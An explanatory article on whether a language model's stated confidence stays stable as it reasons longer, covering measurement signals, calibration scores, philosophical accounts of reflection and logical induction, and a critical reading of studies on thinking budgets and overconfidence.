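# How Stable a Language Model's Stated Confidence Is When It Reasons for Longer

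## What stated confidence is and how extra reasoning can change it

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its stated confidence is the figure, such as 85%, or the phrase, such as "highly likely", that it usually gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Stated confidence helps people decide whether to accept, check or discard an answer, and anyone who can send the model a message can get it.

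A model's stated confidence can change if it reasons for longer first. On the same question, it might give 60% when it replies at once and 90% after ten thousand tokens of reasoning. You can't tell from either number whether even more reasoning would have changed it again. Experiments on this have produced results that look contradictory, in good part because researchers use "confidence" and "more reasoning" to mean quite different things.

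### Between question and answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. According to *Reasoning models*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, this takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Each new token depends on the question and everything the model has written since, so a calculation, a doubt or a discarded guess becomes input for the tokens that follow. The model writes a marker to end the reasoning before it writes the answer.

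Users of OpenAI's models can see a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text. This is probably one reason so many experiments use models whose weights anyone can download, where researchers can read the raw reasoning, interrupt it or add to it.

### Four ways to spend more compute

Reasoning compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after training is over. It is usually raised through a setting, such as a thinking budget, which caps the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts budgets of up to 24,576 tokens, though Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes the cap as soft, and Google replaced it with a few coarse levels from Gemini 3 onwards. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A model on high effort may still write little about an easy question,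 and Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. Because the setting does not fix the amount of reasoning, anyone who compares "low" with "high" has to count the tokens to measure the difference.

A researcher can also make a model reason past the point where it would have stopped. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a technique for this in *s1*, called budget forcing. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the closing marker and appends the word "Wait", so the model continues. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rechecks the word after a "Wait" and finds three. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME), forcing raised their model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems, and the gains flattened out at six extensions.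 *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares two versions of the method. One appends "Wait" a chosen number of times without limiting how much the model writes, and the other keeps appending it until the reasoning reaches an exact length.

More tokens do not guarantee more useful reasoning. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model under a cap of about 4,000 tokens, then making it continue up to four times by inserting "Wait". The model wrote roughly 2,600 extra tokens per question but, with a generous overall limit, solved no more AIME problems than before.

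Budget forcing can also shorten reasoning. The researcher cuts the chain off at any chosen point and inserts the closing marker and a cue such as "Final Answer:", which makes the model reply at once. This reply, called a forced answer, shows what the model would have answered at that point, and the researcher can ask for its confidence at the same time.

The remaining two methods leave the original chain of thought unchanged. One is to run the question several times from scratch and compare the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues class this as parallel rather than sequential compute because the runs are independent. Mistakes in one run can't be corrected in another, but the final answer can be chosen by a vote across runs. The other method is a second look, in which the model is given the question and its own earlier answer and judges whether that answer is correct. In *When Should a Language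 Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the judgement is a single word, "True" or "False", so it adds very little compute. A second look that includes a new chain of thought can use as much compute as the first attempt.

### Four signals of confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the main alternatives: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, agreement among repeated responses, and a probe trained on the model's internal states.

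Even the direct question has no standard wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt with ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), and forbids the model to reason about its choice. Yoon and colleagues also use ten classes but instruct the model to reason about its confidence first. The wording can matter a great deal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models and asked for confidence in three formats. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Those numbers had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the verbal labels the same models chose in another format (1 would mean identical ordering). These are old models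 without extended reasoning, so the results are a reason to be careful about how confidence is measured, but they don't estimate how current systems behave.

The second signal is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. At every step a model computes a probability for each possible next token, and software can multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether stated confidence simply reflects these probabilities in Google's Gemma 3 27B, mostly with trivia questions and with reasoning switched off. Six measures of token probability together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the model's internal activations just after the answer accounted for 38%. Long reasoning can also make token probabilities a worse guide to whether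 an answer is correct. Once a chain of reasoning contains the words "so the answer must be 204", the token "204" is very likely to follow, whether or not it is correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in a model that handles images and text, where the probability of the final answer grew along the chain at much the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

Agreement between repeated runs is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If six of eight runs end in 17, agreement is 75%. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, point out that the scale is coarse when there are few runs (with two runs, agreement can only be 50% or 100%). Agreement also measures how reproducible an answer is, not how likely it is to be true, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every run.

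A probe is a small, separate classifier that turns a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, into a probability. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a linear version with the formula p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from questions with known answers, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, and what its output measures depends on its training labels. For example, Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, not whether the answer was right. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the same information to state its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence at positions in the text where changing the activations had no effect on the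 stated figure.

The four signals are not interchangeable, though researchers often treat them as if they were. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, raw stated confidence had a pooled correlation of under 0.09 with the probe and with agreement. A finding that confidence rises with reasoning may therefore hold for one signal but not for another on the same questions.

### Scoring the numbers

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Three scores are common, and ten made-up answers are enough to compute all three.

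| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.10 and 0.20 and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90%, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, and dividing by the ten answers gives 0.225. Lower is better for both ECE and Brier.

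AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

Suppose the model had instead given 60% to all ten answers. Because six of the ten are right, ECE would fall to zero. But the stated confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC would drop to 0.5 and the Brier score would worsen to 0.24. This happens in real data. On the 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues had all the signals they were comparing, recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, about half the 0.070 for agreement between runs, mostly because it stayed near the average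 accuracy. Agreement between runs separated right from wrong answers better and had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the stated figures. Replacing 90% and 60% in the table with 20% and 10% would not change it. Del and colleagues prefer AUROC because stated figures are often on the wrong scale but in a useful order. On mathematics tasks, they got an AUROC of 0.71 using stated confidence from one run, and 0.84 when they averaged it with agreement over two runs, so each signal seems to contain information that the other lacks.

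Longer reasoning can change a model's answers as well as its stated confidence, so a lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean that the model adjusted its confidence. For example, if a model states 90% confidence in every answer and longer reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to zero.

### Convergence, oscillation, drift and the flat line

The readings below are invented. Each row shows stated confidence, in per cent, after a growing number of reasoning tokens.

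| Series | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 55 | 78 | 71 | 72 |
| Oscillation | 60 | 85 | 55 | 82 |
| Drift (average of many questions) | 60 | 68 | 76 | 84 |
| Flat | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Convergence means that changes shrink as compute grows. In the first row, the changes are 23 points, then 7, then 1. Oscillation means that the reading keeps moving back and forth, as in the second row, where the last swing is about as large as the first. Answers can also oscillate, for instance from B to D and back to B.

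Drift is change in a direction that was predictable in advance, and a single question can't show it. Confidence on one question may rise because the model happened to find a proof. But if average confidence rises over many questions, anyone who saw the earlier figure could have predicted a higher one later. An ideal reasoner's confidence would have no such predictable change, a condition known as the martingale property. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines drift precisely for a related quantity, the probability that an answer forced at a given step is right. It splits each change into two parts, Δ = b + η, where b is the drift, meaning the change expected given everything written so far, and η is a surprise that averages zero.

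Drift and convergence can occur together, as in a series of averages that runs 60, 75, 82, 84. Whether the changes are shrinking can also depend on how the readings are spaced. The third row rises by 8 points each time, but the first rise took 1,000 tokens and the last took 12,000. The changes therefore shrink quickly per token but stay the same size each time the budget quadruples.

The stated confidence in the fourth row stays the same, which has two possible explanations. The question may already be settled, as it would be if a model spent 16,000 tokens reasoning about the capital of France. Or the stated confidence may not reflect the reasoning, as in a case from *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) where a model hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and still gave it 9 out of 10. The four readings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Forced answers can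 help, because if their accuracy over a set of questions rises from 40% to 80% while the stated confidence stays at 80, the stated confidence does not reflect the effect of the reasoning.

### Two comparisons that look alike

A column heading such as "4,000 tokens" can refer to either of two experiments. In one, the researcher asks the same question at several token budgets and measures the model's stated confidence in a separate run for each. In the other, the model writes a single chain of reasoning, and the researcher measures its stated confidence at successive points, usually by forcing it to answer at each one.

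Yoon and colleagues give an example that follows a single chain of reasoning. A reasoning model answers "Cleisthenes" to a history question, and they force an answer and a confidence figure after every token. The answer is correct and never changes. The confidence rises when a supporting fact appears in the chain, falls when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and rises again when he is ruled out. Researchers can also track other signals along a chain. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes sampling several answers from each partial chain and measuring the share that match the most common answer.

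The two designs have different weaknesses. Separate runs differ by chance as well as by budget, so the researcher has to repeat each budget several times to tell whether a jump from 60% to 85% is more than sampling noise. A single chain avoids that problem, but forcing an answer at 1,000 tokens interrupts reasoning that was heading for a much later conclusion, and a model set to low effort might have organised those 1,000 tokens differently. Chains also end at different lengths, so the readings at 16,000 tokens come only from questions the model was still reasoning about at that point, which tend to be the hard ones.

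Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how unfinished chains are treated. Zavidnyi and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, a limit of about 4,000 tokens on graduate-level science questions. The model hit the limit before finishing on 96% of attempts, so it mostly gave no answer. Forcing an answer at the same limit raised accuracy by 56 percentage points. Guessing among four options would account for some of that gain, but accuracy also rose by 9 points on the AIME problems, where a guess is very unlikely to be right.

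A confidence reading taken in the middle of a chain can also refer to either of two probabilities. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* separates the probability that the model's answer would be right if it had to answer now (current-answer accuracy) from the probability, judged at the same point, that the answer it reaches by continuing will be right (final-answer accuracy). A model halfway through a long but routine calculation might have a 20% chance of being right if stopped there and a 95% chance if allowed to finish. The two probabilities are guaranteed to be equal only when the chain ends, and a prompt that asks "how confident are you?" halfway through does not specify which one to report.

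## How an ideal reasoner's confidence should behave as it thinks longer

To judge whether a change in confidence is a fault, we need some idea of how confidence should change as a reasoner thinks longer. Philosophers and mathematicians have studied this, mostly without language models in mind. Their rough answer is that a good reasoner's probability may change a lot, but not in a direction the reasoner could have predicted.

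### Learning by thought alone

Standard probability theory does not account for the time a reasoner needs to think. It requires the reasoner to be certain of every logical truth and to give a claim no more probability than anything that follows from it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how poorly these rules fit a real calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeyed the rules would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without having computed it.

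Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of a first-year logic student who must find out whether ((p → q) → p) → p is true whatever p and q stand for. The student draws up a truth table, with a row for each of the four combinations of true and false, and works out the formula row by row. It is surely not irrational for the student to be unsure at first and grow surer as each row comes out true, even though the student has observed nothing new about the world.

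Suppose the student gives each unchecked row a 90% chance of coming out true, independently of the others. The probability for the whole formula starts at 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and rises to 73%, 81%, 90% and 100% as the rows come out true. If any row comes out false, the probability drops to zero.

Pettigrew builds on Ian Hacking's idea of a personally possible world, a way things might be that a person has not yet ruled out, even if it contains a hidden contradiction. Observation and deduction both eliminate such worlds. For example, a reasoner may consider three sentences A, B and C without noticing that C means "A or B". All eight combinations of true and false are then open, and the reasoner may give C a lower probability than A without fault. Noticing what C means rules out four of the combinations, and the reasoner must then give C a probability at least as high as A's and B's, and no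 higher than their sum.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Pettigrew keeps the argument but counts a loss as certain only if it occurs in every possible world the person has not ruled out. The demands on a reasoner then get stricter as it thinks and rules out more worlds.

### Large changes and predictable changes

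A limit on how probabilities may change over time comes from the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is a person's credence (degree of belief) now and Cr₁ is their credence later. On the supposition that they will later give A a credence of r, they should give it r already. If they don't know what their later credence will be, their current one should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. The martingale property is this last condition applied at every step:

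E[pₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t] = pₜ

Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.70 and expects an hour of thought to move it to 0.95 with probability 2/3 or to 0.20 with probability 1/3. The average is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.70, so the property holds. The reasoner knows its confidence will change a lot, but a 25-point rise is twice as likely as a 50-point fall, so the two cancel out on average. If the chance of reaching 0.95 were 9/10 instead, the average would be 0.875, and the current 0.70 would be too low.

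So counting rises and falls is a poor test. Over 300 questions like this one, confidence would rise on about 200 and fall on about 100, and the average would stay the same. It was also fine for the logic student's confidence to rise at every step, because before the first row the student had a 90% chance of moving up to 72.9% and a 10% chance of dropping to zero, which averages out to the 65.6% they started from.

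A betting argument also supports reflection. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if A is true. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.70 today and is sure to give it 0.80 tomorrow should be willing to sell the ticket for 70 cents today and buy it back for 80 cents tomorrow. They lose 10 cents whether or not A is true.

The martingale property also limits oscillation. If it holds at every step, the squared changes in a probability that starts at p add up, on average, to at most p(1 − p). The changes are uncorrelated, so their squares add up, on average, to the growth in the average squared probability, which starts at p² and cannot exceed p. Starting from 0.70, the limit is 0.21. The hour of thought in the example uses 2/3 × 0.25² + 1/3 × 0.50² = 0.125 of it, which leaves 0.085 for all later thinking. A series such as 60%, 85%, 55%, 82% uses 0.225 of the 0.24 available from 60%. One question might behave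 like that by chance, but if a set of questions did so on average, almost nothing would be left for further swings.

### A fixed claim and a changing answer

The martingale property applies to the probability of one fixed claim, but stated confidence usually concerns whether the reasoner's current answer is right, and that answer can change.

Suppose the claim in the example is the "yes" answer to a yes-or-no question. At 0.70, the reasoner answers yes with 70% confidence. If thinking raises the claim's probability to 0.95, it still answers yes, with 95% confidence. If thinking lowers the probability to 0.20, it switches to no, with 80% confidence. Its average confidence after thinking is therefore 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.90. This 20-point rise is predictable even though the reasoner has made no mistake, and accuracy rises by the same amount.

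Current-answer accuracy is the reasoner's chance of being right if stopped now, and final-answer accuracy is its chance of being right after an hour of thinking. Suppose these start at 70% and 90%. Final-answer accuracy refers to a fixed event (the answer given after the hour is correct), so the reasoner's estimate of it should not drift. Current-answer accuracy can be expected to rise whenever more thinking might improve the answer. A rise in a language model's average confidence is therefore evidence of a fault only if accuracy fails to rise with it or if the researcher has held the claim fixed.

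### Expecting to reason badly

Reflection has well-known counterexamples, which Briggs sorts into six types. In one, from the philosopher David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, someone who knows they are about to take the drug must already be 99% sure that they will be able to fly. In another, a person eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal. They will remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten, so their later credence that they ate it tonight will be 10%. They should not adopt that credence while they are still eating.

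Briggs's solution is to attach two conditions. A person must obey reflection if they are certain that they will revise their credences correctly in the light of what they learn, and certain that what they learn will be true. Hardly anyone can be certain of either, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D_r

D_r is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of r to exceed what their evidence will support. Briggs gives the example of Persi, a magician so persuasive that you will believe whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a further 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so your evidence will support a credence of 0.95 in heads. Your later credence will be 1, so D_r is 0.05. Your credence in heads today, on the supposition that you will later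 be certain of it, should therefore be 0.95.

The formula also applies to thinking. Suppose the reasoner from the earlier example has kept records, and only 80% of the claims that they reasoned their way up to 0.95 on were true. D_r at 0.95 is then 0.15. If their low figure of 0.20 is trustworthy, their credence now should be 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.60, though their average credence after an hour will be 0.70. They are right to stay at 0.60 for now, even though they can foresee the ten-point rise.

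By contrast, Briggs's small-town scientist thinks they have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, after three months. Briggs accepts that reflection applies here, so if the doubts will be well founded, the scientist should be less confident today. A predictable change in the probability assigned to a fixed claim therefore indicates that either the present figure or the later reasoning is faulty. A statistical test that finds such changes in a language model does not show which is at fault.

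Passing the test also doesn't show that a reasoner is reliable. Briggs discusses "Rational Joe", a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe expects to overrate his evidence as much as he underrates it, so his errors cancel, D_r is zero, and he obeys reflection without being especially reliable. A reasoner who never changes a probability also has the martingale property, because there are no changes to predict.

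Briggs holds that the betting argument fails to distinguish two defects. Someone with incoherent credences has beliefs that cannot all be right. Someone who suspects they will take LSQ can lose money on the same kind of bets, but only because they doubt their future judgement, which they may be right to do.

### A market in mathematical claims

Briggs derives these results from the ordinary laws of probability, which again assumes that the reasoner already knows all of logic. Pettigrew points out a related problem with some standard arguments for how to revise credences. They require a person to compare revision plans by their expected results, which is impossible if thinking eliminates worlds to which the person had never given a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues instead present a mathematical model of a reasoner that learns purely by deduction and computing time.

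A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises it each "day" as a slow theorem prover releases proved sentences. The probability of a sentence is the price at which traders can buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A trader can be any strategy whose daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number (polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof arrived, gain 50 cents a day forever. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

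Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. Each day the program combines a growing number of traders into one firm, giving the later ones less weight. It then searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the firm never makes more than a dollar in total. Suitable prices always exist because traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change.

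Prices must converge because a trader could exploit them if they didn't. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it each time the price rose above 60, making at least 20 cents per round trip. If the trader never held more than one share, the risk would be very small. The profit would grow without limit, which the definition rules out, so the price must settle. Similar trades force the settled prices to be coherent. The price of a provable sentence goes to 1 and that of a refutable one to 0, and if two sentences exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. Sentences that the axioms leave open settle strictly between 0 and 1.

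Two theorems concern the inductor's trust in its own later prices. The first is a form of reflection for learning by thought:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

Here φₙ is the nth in a list of sentences that a computer can generate efficiently, f(n) is some later day, and ≈ means that the gap shrinks to nothing as n grows. Today's price ends up equal to today's estimate of the later price. The second theorem amounts roughly to this:

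E_now[φ | P_later(φ) > p] ≳ p

The inductor's current estimate for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if today's unconditional price is low. Some sentences about the inductor's own prices are exceptions, such as "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 50 cents". The model has no counterpart to LSQ. Later prices come from the same procedure with more proofs and more computing time, so the inductor has no reason to discount them.

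These are guarantees about the long run. They leave three things open that matter for anyone watching a reasoner with a finite budget.

The rate of convergence has no computable bound. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of 1. With such a program, one could check a sentence's price after the computed day, and a price that was still too low would show that the sentence had no proof. This test would eventually identify every unprovable sentence, because their prices settle below 1. The program could therefore be used to decide which sentences are provable, which is known to be impossible.

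The theory also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day. If every price were set to zero on day 23, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because the definition allows any finite number of bad days.

An ideal reasoner's confidence also need not approach its final value steadily. For example, if there is no shortcut for predicting extremely distant digits of π, the probability it assigns to one of them being a 7 will stay near 10%, possibly for a very long time, and then go to 0% or 100% once the computation finishes. A long period without change therefore doesn't show that a probability has settled. Other probabilities rise and fall along the way as the reasoner learns one logical relationship after another.

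Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Logical inductors also model a chain of thought only loosely, because a chain of thought is short and addresses a single question, while an inductor works on all sentences at once and has no obvious way to focus on one. The conclusions that carry over to language models are mainly negative. A model whose confidence changes between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens has not broken any rule of ideal reasoning, and convergence "in the limit" does not help anyone decide how many tokens are enough.

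### Errors that a reasoner could have predicted

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a more modest kind of reasoner called a heuristic estimator. This is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π) based on those arguments alone. In the paper's running example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no arguments, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

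Their guiding principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and they give two formal versions. The first, iterated estimation, is the martingale property for arguments instead of time:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where Π′ is part of Π

If G has seen only some of the arguments, its estimate of what it would conclude from all of them should be its present estimate. The second, error orthogonality, is

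G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, where Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π

The first bracket is the error that remains in the estimate of Y after G has used all the arguments. The formula requires this error to be uncorrelated, by G's own estimate, with G's estimate of any other quantity X.

The second condition also rules out an estimator that reacts too weakly. Suppose that proving a digit is 9 raises the estimated total by 2.25 instead of 4.5, and proving a digit is 0 lowers it by 2.25 instead of 4.5. The changes average zero, so nobody could predict their direction in advance. But the errors are predictable afterwards, because the estimate is too low after every high digit and too high after every low one. The estimator therefore fails the second condition when X is the digit. Similarly, a reasoner's confidence can be free of drift and still respond too little to what the reasoner has found.

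Christiano and colleagues find both conditions attractive but hard to use. An algorithm could satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat" if it recognised any question about its own later estimate and repeated its present one, but this would not make it better at estimating. The conditions also refer to G's estimates of its own output, so they help little in working out what G should return for a simple expression.

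An alternative is to drop the self-reference and require errors to average zero over a known collection of problems. They found difficulties with this in both cases they studied. For products of correlated random variables, they proved that computing an accurate estimator of a simple (linear) form is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting problems with no known efficient solution. For the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant that uses only plus signs, an estimator with the required accuracy still sometimes gave impossible answers, such as negative values for matrices with all positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. They conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

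### Resilience

Two people can give the same probability but differ in how easily it would change. Philosophers call a credence "resilient", a term associated with Brian Skyrms, if further evidence would move it little. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another coin's chance of heads was chosen at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An ideal reasoner would give a 50% probability of heads on the next toss of either coin. After seeing each coin land heads ten times in a row, it would still give 50% for the first but 11/12, or about 92%, for the second.

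The idea carries over to thought fairly well. Before any calculation, "the sixth decimal digit of √101 is a 5" and "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 5" should both get about 10%. A few minutes of arithmetic will take the first to 100%, while no feasible amount of thinking is likely to shift the second. The squared changes from earlier can measure how much uncertainty a reasoner expects thinking to remove. At 0.70, total uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the hour of thought was expected to remove 0.125 of it, or about 60%. Another reasoner might also be at 0.70 but expect the hour to remove none. That difference, which the stated number doesn't show, matters to anyone choosing between acting now and thinking longer.

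With unlimited thinking, the probability of every provable claim goes to 1 and that of every refutable claim goes to 0, so an intermediate probability for such a claim can be resilient only to a limited amount of thought, such as an hour or 10,000 tokens. Resilience to thought is also harder to estimate than resilience to evidence. Someone about to toss a coin ten times can list the possible results and work out their credence after each one. A reasoner who could list the possible results of an hour of thought, and their credence after each, would often have done much of the thinking already.

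Resilient confidence can also be wrong. If someone makes the same mistake every time they check a sum, checking it again the same way will not change their confidence in the wrong answer.

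## Larger thinking budgets and rising confidence on factual questions

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence changed when it answered the same questions with different thinking budgets. The tests covered the model's full range, from 0 to 24,576 tokens, and the paper concluded that longer reasoning makes models overconfident.

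### Predicting how sure the experts were

Lacombe and colleagues' main test uses 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. The scientists who write these reports end many statements with a label such as "high confidence", based on the evidence and how far experts agree about it. Lacombe and colleagues hid the labels and had the model choose between low, medium, high and very high. They set a similar task with substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

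Overconfidence was measured by scoring the climate labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and comparing the model's average with the experts'. It rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, overconfidence rose from 15.6% with no thinking to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements changed less regularly. The model matched 41.7% of the experts' labels (125 of 300) with no thinking, 45.0% (135) at its best budget of between 64 and 192 tokens, about 35.7% (107) at 768 tokens, and 41.7% again at the maximum. The gain of ten statements could easily be chance. The drop of 28 from the best budget to 768 tokens is harder to attribute to chance, although picking out the best and worst of many budgets makes any difference look bigger.

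The main limit of the experiment is that the model never gave its confidence in its own answer. It predicted how confident the experts were, which is a different measure; a model can, for example, be 95% sure that the right label is "low". Lacombe and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean a tendency to overrate the experts' certainty. That matters to someone who asks a chatbot how well established a claim is, but it doesn't show that the model overrates its own chance of being right. Testing that would have required asking the model how likely its chosen label was to match the experts'.

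They write in their abstract that larger budgets "consistently" impair calibration. The word fits the cancer task fairly well, since accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason and was 62.2% at the maximum budget. It doesn't fit the climate task, where accuracy rose, fell and then returned to its starting value. The overconfidence figures they quote also stop at 384 tokens, less than 2% of the maximum budget.

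Even the recovery may have little to do with extra reasoning. Lacombe and colleagues plot their results against the token cap, not the number of tokens the model used. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave the same model short factual questions under increasingly large caps. In one test, it averaged about 190, 290 and 350 tokens as the cap rose. If it wrote as little about the climate statements, it would usually have stopped well short of 8,192 tokens, so raising the cap to 24,576 would have made almost no difference.

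Web search had a much larger effect than any thinking budget. On the climate statements, it raised the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 48.7% to 89.3%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models lack information more than they lack reasoning. But the models may have looked up the answers, because the climate reports are online with each label printed straight after its statement, and the researchers describe no step to keep the reports out of the search results.

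The statements may also have contained little that reasoning could use. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 statements at once, it eventually wrote a short script that chose labels by looking for words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The script scored 40.7%, one percentage point below Gemini 2.5 Flash with no thinking.

### Low, medium and high effort

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. They tested four reasoning models on five sets of questions, but varied the reasoning effort for only two, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. For o3-mini they used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. For Claude they estimated how many thinking tokens each of those settings corresponded to and used the estimates as thinking budgets.

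The results, averaged over the two models, varied by question set. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither changed much. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly at least once while the set was being built. On these questions, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more.

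On average across the question sets, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration. The abstract's claim that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" therefore describes the SimpleQA results better than the overall results. Calibration also improved with more reasoning in some experiments that follow a single chain of reasoning and in some that score probability forecasts.

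Confidence probably rose on GPQA too. If the models were overconfident throughout, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Accuracy rose by 10.8 and ECE fell by 5.5, so if both changes are in percentage points, average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. On this reading, GPQA differs from SimpleQA in that accuracy rose faster than confidence.

Mei and colleagues also looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average stated confidence. From low to high effort, that confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. The researchers take this to mean that deeper reasoning reinforces a model's mistakes.

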